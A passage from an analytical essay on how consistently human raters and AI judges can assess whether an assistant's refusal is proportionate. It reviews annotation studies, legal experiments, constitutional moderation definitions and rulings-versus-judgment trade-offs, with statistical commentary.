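The Maltese pilot in *Annotating for Hate Speech* supports this hope. Its 24 participants, mostly academics and students, labelled 15 reader comments on news stories. Twelve of them read the definition of hate speech in Malta's criminal code and said whether each comment met it. The other twelve filled in a form that did not ask about hate speech. They said whether the comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whether a negative comment targeted an individual or a group, and which group. They then chose how the comment expressed this attitude, from options such as insult, stereotyping, suggestion and threat, and said whether any suggestion called for violence.

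To compare the two groups, the researchers had to turn the second group's answers into a yes or no. They counted a comment as hate speech if the rater said it was negative, targeted a minority, and contained a suggestion or a threat. Agreement was 76.8% in the first group and 84.6% in the second, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.54 and 0.69.

The rows for Fleiss' kappa and Randolph's kappa in that table are probably swapped. With two possible answers, Randolph's kappa, like PABAK, is twice the raw agreement minus one. That formula gives 0.54 and 0.69, which the table lists as Fleiss' kappa. The real Fleiss values are then presumably 0.48 and 0.58, which the table lists as Randolph's. With those values, agreement is still higher on the narrower questions, but it is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale in both groups.

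The study was also very small, with twelve raters and fifteen comments. If a single comment that split the raters six to six had become unanimous, average agreement would have risen by 3.6 percentage points, so slightly more than two such changes would account for the whole gain. The researchers picked three comments of each of five kinds, from calls for violence to friendly remarks, so agreement might be quite different in an ordinary comment section.

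Some of the gain probably came from the researchers' rule rather than from clearer thinking by the raters. If a rater in the second group found a comment negative, aimed at migrants and full of stereotypes, the rule counted that as a "no", even if the rater would have called the comment hate speech when asked. The corrected kappas imply that about a third of the first group's answers were "yes", compared with about a quarter of the second group's. The rule replaced twelve raters' private thresholds with one that the researchers chose. Having a single threshold is an advantage, and the proportionality test offers it too, because a refusal that fails any one question is unjustified. But agreement on the verdict then depends partly on the researchers' choice of rule as well as on the raters' judgments.

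*A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison using the German law against incitement to hatred. Public prosecutors judged 156 invented posts, relying on their training. Some laypeople read the statute and decided directly whether each post was punishable. Others answered smaller questions, from which the researchers derived the verdict. Laypeople who decided directly agreed very little with each other. The smaller questions made laypeople more consistent and brought their verdicts closer to the prosecutors'. The prosecutors agreed strongly without the smaller questions, though they all came from one specialist centre and may have shared its way of judging posts.

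The results were less encouraging when Zufall and colleagues adapted the questions to EU law and built a larger dataset. Two laypeople labelled 1,000 posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them with the same questions. The kappas were as follows:

| Question | The two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a target group? | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
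| Does the post incite hatred? | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Does it incite violence? | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Does it incite either? | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Is it punishable? (derived) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. This doesn't quite fit their method, because the last stage involved no interpretation. A post counted as punishable if it targeted a relevant group and incited hatred or violence. The lower kappa for the verdict more likely reflects disagreements that accumulated across the questions, along with the rarity of punishable posts, which made up about 4% of the dataset. Splitting the legal test separated out the hard interpretive question, whether a post incited hatred, but didn't make it easier. One of the laypeople agreed with the lawyer on that question no more often than chance would predict.

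Other research gives little reason to expect that more questions will always help. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* notes that complex labelling schemes typically produce lower agreement than simple yes-or-no ones, although the studies it compares used different posts. People can also be fairly consistent when they judge something as a whole. In *ICLE++* (2026), two annotators scored student essays for overall quality and for separate traits, with an alpha of 0.755 for overall quality and above 0.6 for each trait. However, scoring the traits may have made their overall scores more consistent.

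### Lawyers judging a military plan

The experiment in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* used the proportionality test itself, whereas hate speech and essays are only analogies. In the summer of 2013, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon recruited 331 Israeli legal experts. About half were studying for a master's degree in law, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill two militants in Gaza with an airstrike.

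The versions combined four goals with four levels of threat to rights. The least worthy goal was punishment. The other three were to prevent rocket fire expected within 24 hours, and the most worthy of these targeted the commanders organising it. The greatest threat to rights came from a strike on a car in Gaza City, with no mention of whether soldiers could arrest the men instead. In the version with the least threat, the men were on a motorcycle outside the city, where few bystanders were at risk, and arrest was impossible.

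The experts then answered four yes-or-no questions. Was the goal worthy? Was the plan adequate and effective for achieving it? Was the plan a practical way to achieve the goal with minimal infringement of human rights? Was the proportion between the expected advantage and the infringement adequate? Finally, they freely judged how proportionate the plan was on a scale from 1 to 6, where 4 or more meant proportionate.

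The experimenters derived three verdicts from each person's answers:

| Basis of the verdict | Plans approved |
|---|---|
| "Yes" to the balancing question | 75.9% |
| "Yes" to all four questions | 45.2% as printed, but probably about 51% |
| Free judgment of 4 or more | 80.3% |

The printed figure of 45.2% is probably a mistake. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* also reports that requiring all four answers reduced approval by 24.0 percentage points, but a fall from 75.9% to 45.2% is 30.7 points. The regression table supports the smaller drop. It gives the effect of the full test as −1.09 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of approval by about 0.34. Approval of 75.9% means odds of 3.15 to 1, so the full test lowers them to about 1.06 to 1, or 51% approval, which is close to the reported drop. The same calculation for the free judgment gives 80.4%, almost exactly the printed figure.

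These experts' approval was 20 points higher when the strike's goal was to prevent an attack than when it was punishment, and almost 24 points higher when the strike was outside the city than when it was inside. Other facts that ought to matter, such as whether a similar attack had recently killed people or only injured them, had no clear effect.

People's politics affected their approval more than any single fact did. Hawks approved 90.9% of the time, people in the centre 78.1% and doves 52.1%. The facts seem to have changed approval by similar amounts among hawks and doves, so politics apparently affected how ready people were to approve any plan but not how they responded to its details.

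Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, the full test made verdicts neither more sensitive to the facts nor less dependent on politics than balancing alone did. If anything, politics had a larger effect on the full test. Each step to the left on the five-point political scale reduced the odds of approval by about 64% on the balancing question and about 72% on the full test, although the difference between the two narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

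This result is evidence against the idea that a list of questions will make raters set their politics aside. But the experiment was not a proper test of asking step by step, because all three verdicts came from the same people and the same questionnaire. Everyone answered the four questions before giving a free judgment, and nobody answered the balancing question alone. The experimenters acknowledge that people asked only the balancing question might have been more cautious about approving. The experiment therefore compares three ways of scoring one questionnaire, and doesn't show what would happen if different people filled in different ones.

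It also didn't measure agreement directly. Each expert read only one plan, with about 21 people per version, so the study couldn't show whether two experts would repeatedly disagree about the same plans. Targeted killing is also an extremely divisive subject in Israel. People may find it easier to put their politics aside when they judge a refusal to write about a councillor's divorce.

In a later experiment, reported in *Necessity or balancing*, Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) found that people protect rights more when they apply the necessity test than when they apply balancing. So two teams of raters could each be perfectly consistent and still reach different verdicts, because one team's form emphasised milder alternatives and the other's emphasised the final weighing.

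### Why the separate answers may not be separate

A rater's overall impression of a refusal may colour every step answer, which psychologists call the halo effect.

The lawyers' answers provide some evidence of this. About 80% of them called the plan proportionate in the free judgment, but only about 51% had approved it on all four questions. At least 29% must therefore have called the plan proportionate moments after giving an answer under which it failed. The overall verdicts were much closer to the answers on balancing, and the experimenters suggest that the lawyers treated balancing as the pivotal question. That would fit legal opinion. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, calls balancing the most important of the proportionality tests.

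The political results suggest that politics influenced answers to the earlier questions too. Suppose 91% of hawks and 52% of doves approve a plan on balancing, so that the hawks' odds of approval are about nine times the doves'. If politics had no influence on the three earlier questions, and 68% of the approvers in each camp answered "yes" to all of them, 62% of hawks and 35% of doves would approve the plan on the full test. The hawks' odds would then be only three times the doves'. In the experiment, the political effect did not shrink like this, so hawks and doves must have answered at least one of the earlier questions differently.

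Doves may disagree with hawks about suitability because they sincerely believe that targeted killings don't prevent attacks. The experiment cannot distinguish this belief from a general dislike of the plan. Either way, a developer faces a similar problem, because the disagreement extends beyond the balancing question, where a separate set of rules could deal with it.

Even if raters answer every question independently, balancing remains a single judgment. Two raters may agree that refusing to write the satire protects the councillor's privacy a little, and that no milder response would protect it as well. They still have to decide whether that protection is worth the loss to the user, which their earlier answers don't settle. On this kind of question, the experts on the law of war agreed with one another no more than laypeople did, according to *Conference Report*, an account of a meeting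 on proportionality in public policy.

Raters may also do some of the weighing when they assess necessity. According to *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality*, Canadian courts often do this. If most raters do the same, agreement on balancing could be high simply because they have already decided that the controversial refusals fail the necessity test.

Requiring a refusal to pass every question can also reduce how many refusals pass. In the lawyers' experiment, it lowered approval from about 76% to 51%. If the lawyers meant their answers to the earlier questions, the lower figure is the correct result of the test. But the change complicates comparisons of raw agreement before and after a developer introduces the steps, since agreement could fall simply because the verdicts are more evenly split.

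*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes another way splitting a test can go wrong. Procurement experts wanted to sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they offered a buyer, so they split three categories into nine yes-or-no questions. Five AI models answered each question separately for 4,699 sentences. Of the sentences that fit at least one category, 44.6% fit two or more, but the scheme allowed only one label per sentence. Two people could therefore agree on all nine answers and still choose different labels. When human experts labelled some of the sentences, they disagreed most on the boundary between the two categories that overlapped most in the models' answers.

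The proportionality test avoids that problem because it has a rule for combining the answers. But Rair and colleagues also found that some questions were much less stable than others, and the test is exposed to this weakness. When at least one model labelled a sentence a "mandatory requirement", the five models split three to two 38% of the time. The question did not specify whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required. "Equally well" in the necessity question is similarly ambiguous, and dividing the test into steps will not resolve the ambiguity.

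### Designing the questions

Each step question should cover only one thing. The lawyers had to say whether the military plan was "adequate and effective", which is two questions, both more demanding than whether the plan contributed at all to its goal. A lawyer who thought the killing would help a little could reasonably have answered either way.

The necessity question in that experiment had a different weakness. It asked whether the plan involved minimal infringement of human rights but did not list the alternatives, so each lawyer had to think of some. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in a paper on policy analysis, point out that officials who routinely compare several distinct options are already doing much of what the necessity test requires. The form for raters could do this work for them. In the case of the councillor's divorce, it could show the discreet satire and also a satire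 about an unnamed councillor, and ask two questions about each:

- Would this response protect the councillor's privacy as well as a refusal does?
- Would it give the user more of what they asked for?

If either response gets "yes" to both questions, the refusal fails on necessity. Raters can still disagree, but not because only one of them thought of the discreet satire. The drawback is that whoever writes the alternatives influences the result. If they never offer a good alternative, raters will find nearly every refusal necessary.

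Courts leave balancing until last, and raters should leave their overall verdict until last too. A rater who has just called a refusal unjustified may look for a step that it fails. The lawyers' experiment shows that this precaution is not enough, since the lawyers gave their free judgments last and those still differed from their answers on the steps. A developer can measure the effect of order by swapping the necessity and balancing questions for a random half of the raters. If the two halves answer differently, the questions are influencing each other.

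If a rater's own verdict contradicts their answers to the steps, the developer should keep both. The form could ask the rater to explain the contradiction but should not ask them to correct it. Raters who must make their answers consistent may change the step answers to fit the verdict they prefer. The contradiction is also useful evidence that a question is badly worded or that the rule for combining answers is too strict.

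A rater who sees all the questions about one refusal on a single page will find it easy to give the same answer to each. To keep the answers independent, the developer could have the rater answer the suitability question for 50 refusals, then go back to the beginning for necessity. By then the rater will have forgotten many of the earlier answers, and comparing refusals on a single question may help the rater apply one threshold throughout. But the rater has to read every refusal several times, which is expensive for long conversations. Keeping answers independent is much easier with AI judges, because a developer can put each question in a separate prompt, as Rair and colleagues did.

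**Stopping at the first failure** saves time, but it leaves gaps in the data and gives raters a bad incentive. If failing a refusal on its aim ends the item, a tired rater can finish sooner by failing more refusals. If raters must always answer every question, the form takes the same time whatever their answers are.

The later questions then become hypothetical, so they need careful wording. A rater who has decided that the discreet satire would have been enough may count that against the refusal a second time when balancing. The form should ask the rater to suppose that no milder response would have worked, and then say whether protecting the councillor justifies the harm to the user. Lord Braid did much the same in the Scottish church case.

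Giving each question to a different rater is the surest way to stop one person's impression from influencing every answer. A rater who judges only suitability has no overall verdict to defend. The rater who judges balancing will need some of the earlier findings, such as how much protection the refusal adds, and should receive them as fixed facts.

This arrangement may lower agreement on the verdict, because it removes both the bias of single impressions and the agreement they produce. Separate answers are more useful for finding out why a refusal fails, though a developer who wants the highest possible kappa would be tempted to keep the single impression.

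A developer also has to choose between taking the majority answer to each question and taking the majority of the raters' overall verdicts. Suppose three raters all accept a refusal's aim and the final balance, but the first fails it on suitability and the second fails it on necessity. The refusal passes every question by majority, so the first method counts it as justified, even though two of the three raters found it unjustified. If different raters handle each step, only the first method is possible, because nobody has answered all the questions.

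Adding a final rater to read the answers and decide may not help much. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one AI agent read a scientific paper and its reviews and recommended whether to accept it. A second agent received the recommendation along with the same material and made the final decision. In the trials where weak, generic reviews outnumbered a specific one, the second agent's decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Even with instructions to decide independently, its decision matched in 891 of 939. People might be more willing to overrule a colleague, but a developer should check this before paying for an extra reader.

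None of the studies above shows whether working through the steps makes people's own verdicts on proportionality more consistent. *Annotating for Hate Speech* leaves the equivalent question about hate speech for future work. To settle the question for proportionality, researchers could randomly assign raters to two groups that judge the same set of refusals. One group would give only a verdict, and the other would answer the step questions before giving a verdict. If the second group's own verdicts agreed more, the steps would have helped the raters think. The researchers could also derive a verdict from each rater's step answers. If only the derived verdicts agreed more, the improvement would have come from the rule for combining the answers, and the raters would be no closer to agreeing about which refusals are justified.

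## Writing guidance that settles borderline cases

Splitting the test into separate questions still leaves vague words, such as "equally well" in the necessity question. A developer can deal with these by writing a ruling in advance for each type of case that divides raters. Raters then apply the ruling instead of deciding for themselves.

Lawyers would call this replacing a standard with a rule. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and "drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) places the two on a continuum, with judges having less discretion towards the rules end. Balancing starts near the standards end, and each ruling moves part of it towards the rules end.

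### Long definitions of harmful content

Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at the technology company Cisco, applied this approach in detail to content moderation. Their paper, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaces one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with long documents called constitutions. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. Under it, a conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse. The document also contains exclusions, rulings on the boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples with reasons, and an instruction about how readily to flag doubtful cases.

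Six AI models labelled real ChatGPT conversations twice, once with the paragraph and once with the constitution. Berlin and Swanda sampled 1,200 conversations for each of three categories (harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech) and weighted the results to resemble ordinary traffic. Agreement improved most on whether the user intended harassment. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution. Other gains were much smaller. For example, Opus and Gemini 3.1 disagreed about whether a conversation contained hate speech in 2.5 cases per 1,000 with the paragraph and 1.7 with the constitution.

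The 57-fold figure is imprecise, because the margins of error around the two rates allow a ratio anywhere from about 20 to about 300. Part of the improvement may come from narrower categories, since the constitutions exclude a lot that the paragraphs would catch, such as abuse of fictional characters. Flagging fewer conversations lowers disagreement by itself. Two models that each flagged 2% of conversations at random would disagree on 39 per 1,000, but only on 10 per 1,000 if they each flagged 0.5%. This effect can't explain a 57-fold drop, but it might explain some of the smaller ones.

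Berlin and Swanda also compared people with models. Human annotators and AI models read the same constitutions and labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which three raters failed to agree unanimously about the user's intent:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
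| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The large gap on non-violent crime comes mainly from one kind of request. The constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film for free, and HarmBench contains about 100 similar requests. The three people in the table split on about 118 conversations in this category, so piracy could account for most of them. The result shows that a written ruling has little effect if raters keep following their intuition. A short reminder about piracy might have closed most of the gap, even if Berlin and Swanda are right that documents as long as the constitution exceed what people can hold in working memory.

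Cisco sells AI security products, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly because Berlin and Swanda have not released the constitutions. Their categories are also definitions, so a labeller decides whether a conversation has the listed elements and never has to weigh the harm of harassment against the value of letting somebody write it. The results are therefore better evidence about questions such as legal basis than about balancing, where a ruling has to give the outcome of the weighing as well as the meaning of a word.

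### Turning disagreements into rulings

Nobody can foresee every hard case, so Berlin and Swanda wrote their constitutions in rounds:

1. Models from different companies label the same conversations using the current document. Models from one company may share biases, so their agreement would not show that the document is clear.
2. When the models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a particular section and drafts an amendment.
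3. A person accepts, changes or rejects the amendment.
4. The models label the conversations again, to check that the amendment has resolved the disagreement and has not caused new ones.

OpenAI uses a similar procedure to check the rubrics it uses to grade its own models. When a rubric's result conflicts with a human label, reviewers determine whether the rubric, the AI grader's reading of it, or the human label is wrong. Teams writing guidance on proportionality should make the same distinction, because correcting a rater who misread the request doesn't require a new ruling.

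The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures and missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of the 26 conversations it missed, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. A later version still missed 48%. Models can therefore agree closely with each other while applying a definition that leaves out much of what people consider harassment.

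After this process, three of the strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most cases were ambiguous. Each model relied on a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The instruction about how readily to flag doubtful cases was supposed to settle this, but the models interpreted that differently too. An instruction to "give great weight to political satire" would probably fail in the same way, because raters would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

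### Where the marking scheme is silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when guidance doesn't cover a case. In this study of the Thai bar exam, three trained examiners and 26 AI models graded 15 essay answers using the same question, official marking scheme and model answer.

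On the ten answers to the two questions where the scheme covered what mattered, alpha was 0.75 among the examiners and 0.75 among three leading models. On the five answers to the remaining question, alpha was −0.34 among the examiners and 0.68 among the models.

The trouble came from three answers that reached the right result without citing the decisive section of the law. The scheme awards 0 or 1 for a correct result with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 for a correct result with good reasoning. It does not cover this omission. The scores were as follows:

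| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The graders had all noticed the omission and disagreed only about how serious it was. In the case of the councillor's divorce, raters could likewise agree that a discreet satire draws some attention to the marriage but disagree about whether that attention counts as harm.

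Akarajaradwong and colleagues place 22 of the 26 models in or near the lenient examiners' range and three in the middle. The remaining model came close to the strict examiner but did not score consistently in that range. The classification is generous, since an average of 5 was enough to put a model on the lenient side, while the lenient examiners gave between 6 and 8. Some models' scores were in effect a compromise between the strict and lenient readings. None of the models reproduced the strict reading, which a qualified examiner had applied to all three answers.

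This exposes a weakness in Berlin and Swanda's procedure, which uses disagreement between models to find gaps in the guidance. The examiners disagreed over a gap in the Thai marking scheme, but the models mostly filled it the same way, so the procedure could easily have missed it. If every model assumed that extra attention to a divorce was harmless, a developer might never learn that there was a choice to make. Having several people label some of the items as well would help reveal such gaps.

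With only 15 answers, the alphas are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' overall alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The researchers wanted to preserve the examiners' differences, so they held no joint practice session. One more sentence in the marking scheme, setting a maximum score for answers that omit the decisive section, would presumably have removed most of the disagreement.

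### Rules about how to read rules

Courts also have general rules for interpreting a text that does not quite fit the case. For example, a judge may keep to the literal words or ask what the text was for. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tried such rules on AI judges.

He and colleagues asked five models whether assistants' responses complied with 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the five most divisive principles, the researchers then told all the models to follow the same rule of interpretation, and tested twelve different rules this way on 5,000 conversations.

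Judges with no rule of interpretation disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five principles. Many of the twelve rules improved agreement on "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue", but only a few improved agreement on "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The second principle is so vague that telling judges to read it literally gives them little guidance. Rules of interpretation may help just as little with "justify the harm" in the balancing question.

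In a separate experiment, He and colleagues rewrote five principles and left the method of interpretation open. One model judged each conversation under all twelve rules of interpretation. The measure of disagreement was entropy, which is 0 if all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly. A single dissent among the twelve gives about 0.41. These are the averages over 5,000 conversations:

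| Original principle: the response must | Rewritten principle: the response must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
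| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

(One passage in the paper gives the two wordings of the torture principle in reverse, but the list of principles used in the experiment matches the order here.)

The first three changes turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A soup recipe does not infringe anyone's privacy, but it is unclear whether it "respects" privacy. Most ordinary chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture or privacy, so much of the improvement probably came from settling how to judge irrelevant conversations. That is useful, but it does not show that the new wording would help with a satire about a councillor's divorce.

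The new wording can also change what the principle requires. An assistant that writes neutrally about torture neither promotes nor opposes it. Most of the seven people who checked the final versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a developer who wants the assistant to speak out against torture should keep the original wording.

### Precedents

A developer can also give raters past decisions to compare new cases with, as courts do. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this with 95 people. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of crowd workers rated how toxic posts were.

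Some participants worked from written rules. Others saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes and marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable. A program then derived the decision from those precedents. In four of the five groups, these decisions matched the group's own past judgments 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more often than decisions based on written rules did.

After reviewing the past cases, participants also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the same four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. The fifth group, from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, showed the opposite pattern. Its free decisions were 20 points more accurate, and binding precedents made no significant difference.

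In most groups, people were good at recognising which old cases resembled the new one, but reading those cases did little to improve their own verdicts. The gain came from making the precedents binding. A developer who wants consistent labels therefore has a reason to ask raters which earlier case an item most resembles, and to derive the label from that case.

Chen and Zhang measured how well decisions matched a group's past judgments, not how often two raters agreed. Precedents probably help with agreement too, if every rater sees the same ones, but the choice of precedents then matters a great deal. On the councillor item, a rater shown only the Austrian article about the president's marriage would lean towards protecting privacy, while one shown only the Portuguese cartoons would lean towards protecting satire. Showing both would be fairer but would bring back some disagreement, since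 raters would have to decide which case is closer.

### Two rulings for the councillor

Two sample rulings show what guidance on proportionality could look like. Suppose the form tells every rater that the local paper has reported the divorce but not the reasons for it. The ruling on attention deals with necessity:

> If an official's divorce is already public knowledge, only the disclosure of private details counts as harm, not further attention to the divorce. A response that leaves those details out protects the official as well as a refusal does.

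This ruling settles whether attention to the divorce counts as harm, so raters must all answer that the discreet satire protects the councillor as well as a refusal does. The satire also gives the user more, so the refusal fails on necessity.

The ruling on marriage deals with balancing:

> An elected official's marriage is private unless the official has campaigned on family life or the marriage affects official business. If it is private, protecting it outweighs the user's interest in satire that uses its details. Otherwise, the user's interest prevails.

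Under the form's instructions, raters assume at the balancing step that no milder response would have worked. The ruling on marriage removes the disagreement at this step between raters who give most weight to the councillor's office and those who give most weight to the marriage. Because the councillor has not campaigned on family life, all raters must pass the refusal on balancing. The refusal still fails the test overall because it fails necessity. Together, the rulings mean the assistant should have written the discreet satire.

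Both rulings leave smaller questions open. A rater might wonder whether a leaflet with a photograph of the couple counts as campaigning on family life. The developer could follow the Cisco format and add an example that counts, such as a leaflet that promises "a family man you can trust", and one that does not, such as a photograph without comment. New doubtful cases will keep appearing, but they should affect fewer and fewer items.

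The choices behind the rulings are still open to dispute. The ruling on attention favours satire, and the ruling on marriage favours privacy. Another developer could reverse both and get equally consistent answers.

### What the rules cost

A rule saves raters from weighing the two sides, but it can be wrong about cases its author did not think of. For example, the councillor might publish a bestselling memoir about the divorce, and a user might ask for a parody of it. The councillor has still not campaigned on family life, and the marriage does not affect official business, so raters who follow the ruling will agree that protecting the marriage outweighs the parody, which is absurd. Similarly, an exclusion meant for political criticism in Cisco's first harassment document also allowed fabricated scandals about politicians.

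High agreement between raters does not show that the rule they follow is right. Suppose that borderline items have right answers, and that raters who weigh each item find the right answer 80% of the time, independently. Two of them will agree on 68% of items. Now suppose that raters instead follow a rule 97% of the time and give the opposite answer otherwise. They will agree on about 94% of items, however good or bad the rule is. Each rater will be right about 88% of the time if the rule is right about 90% of items, but only about 69% of the time if the rule is right about 70%, which is worse than the 80% they would get by weighing each item.

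Adding more raters does little to make up for a bad rule either, because raters who follow the same rule make the same mistakes. If three independent raters weighed each item instead, their mistakes would partly cancel out, and the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

Long guidance can also make AI judges more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared how models judged a rule by itself and as part of a full set. The verdicts differed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the model, and the judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the full set. A developer could avoid some of this by giving a judge only the rulings for the question it is answering. Berlin and Swanda similarly gave their models the document for one category at a time.

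OpenAI's guidance for its own models has recently come to rely more on judgment. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, as a "formal framework". In October the company reorganised the Spec around five broad values, such as avoiding harm and staying faithful to what people intend. It also dropped most of the style rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

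The change is smaller than it may sound. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models must still respect firm safety boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged and the new version similar to the old one in practice. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the Spec, a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what people really want may become paternalistic.

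Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model does not learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The same criticism applies to guidance for raters. An example in which the assistant refuses to help a child with fractions would not help them judge the case of the councillor.

Raters need less freedom than an assistant, which has to respond immediately to whatever a user asks, including things no rule covers. Raters work through a limited set of items, and the developer can amend a ruling and have them judge the affected items again. He et al. make a related point about law, where vague standards are less risky because institutions such as appeal courts can correct bad interpretations.

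Rulings therefore make more sense for common types of case, and judgment for the rest. In court, the absurdity doctrine allows a judge to disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could accept. Raters who could disregard rulings would soon disagree again, but they could apply the ruling and tick a box on the form if they think the result is wrong. If most raters ticked the box for the parody of the memoir, the developer would know to add an exception for details that the official has chosen to publish.

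## Using AI models as judges

A large developer may want to learn from more refusals than people could label, so AI judges will probably apply most of its guidance. They can read hundreds of lines of rulings before each item, and in the Cisco study they agreed with one another more often than people did. But AI models learn from much the same text, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

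### A test on free-expression cases

The closest test of an AI model on proportionality is in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. Raina and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, the model wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. It had to consider whether there was an interference with free expression, and whether that interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. The last of these four steps includes both necessity and balancing.

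The researchers tried three prompts. In the first, they asked for an assessment without listing any steps. In the second, they included an expert's description of the four steps. In the third, they had GPT-5.4 read the court's official guide to free expression, write its own list of steps and follow it.

Three senior law students compared the assessments of 22 cases with the court's own reasoning. They recorded whether each step was present and scored its completeness from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. Three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) filled in the same form. These were the results:

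| Prompt | Completeness (students) | Completeness (AI judges) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps from the court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

The expert's steps produced the most complete assessments but did not improve the predictions. The gap between 82% and 77% is a single case, 18 correct out of 22 instead of 17. The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%. Average completeness was nearly the same whether the prediction was right (4.27) or wrong (4.20).

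Part of the gain in completeness may come from layout. The expert's prompt told GPT-5.4 to write four titled paragraphs, one per step, and the raters scored those four steps. Without the list of steps, GPT-5.4 still covered nearly everything, though by the students' count it left out lawfulness in about one case in ten.

The students and the AI judges scored GPT-5.4's reasoning with access to the court's answer, rather than applying the test themselves. Their agreement therefore shows how consistently they score an analysis, which is a different skill from deciding whether a restriction was justified. Two raters could both give an analysis of the councillor's divorce 4 out of 5 and still disagree about whether the assistant should have refused.

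### Why the students' agreement looks so low

On completeness, the AI judges had an alpha of 0.41 and the students 0.09. On conciseness, both groups were near zero, at 0.08 and 0.11. Even the highest of these, 0.41, is well below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

The students' alpha was only 0.09 largely because most of their scores were 4 or 5. When scores vary so little, a few one-point differences are enough to bring alpha close to zero, just as a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero when nearly every answer is "yes". Raina and colleagues point out that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and conclude that the students almost always agreed.

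That conclusion is too strong, because two people who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would always be within one point of each other, and their alpha would be about zero. The scores vary too little to show whether the students could tell a fuller analysis of one case from a thinner analysis of another. The average scores are more reassuring, because all three students ranked the three prompts in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 36.

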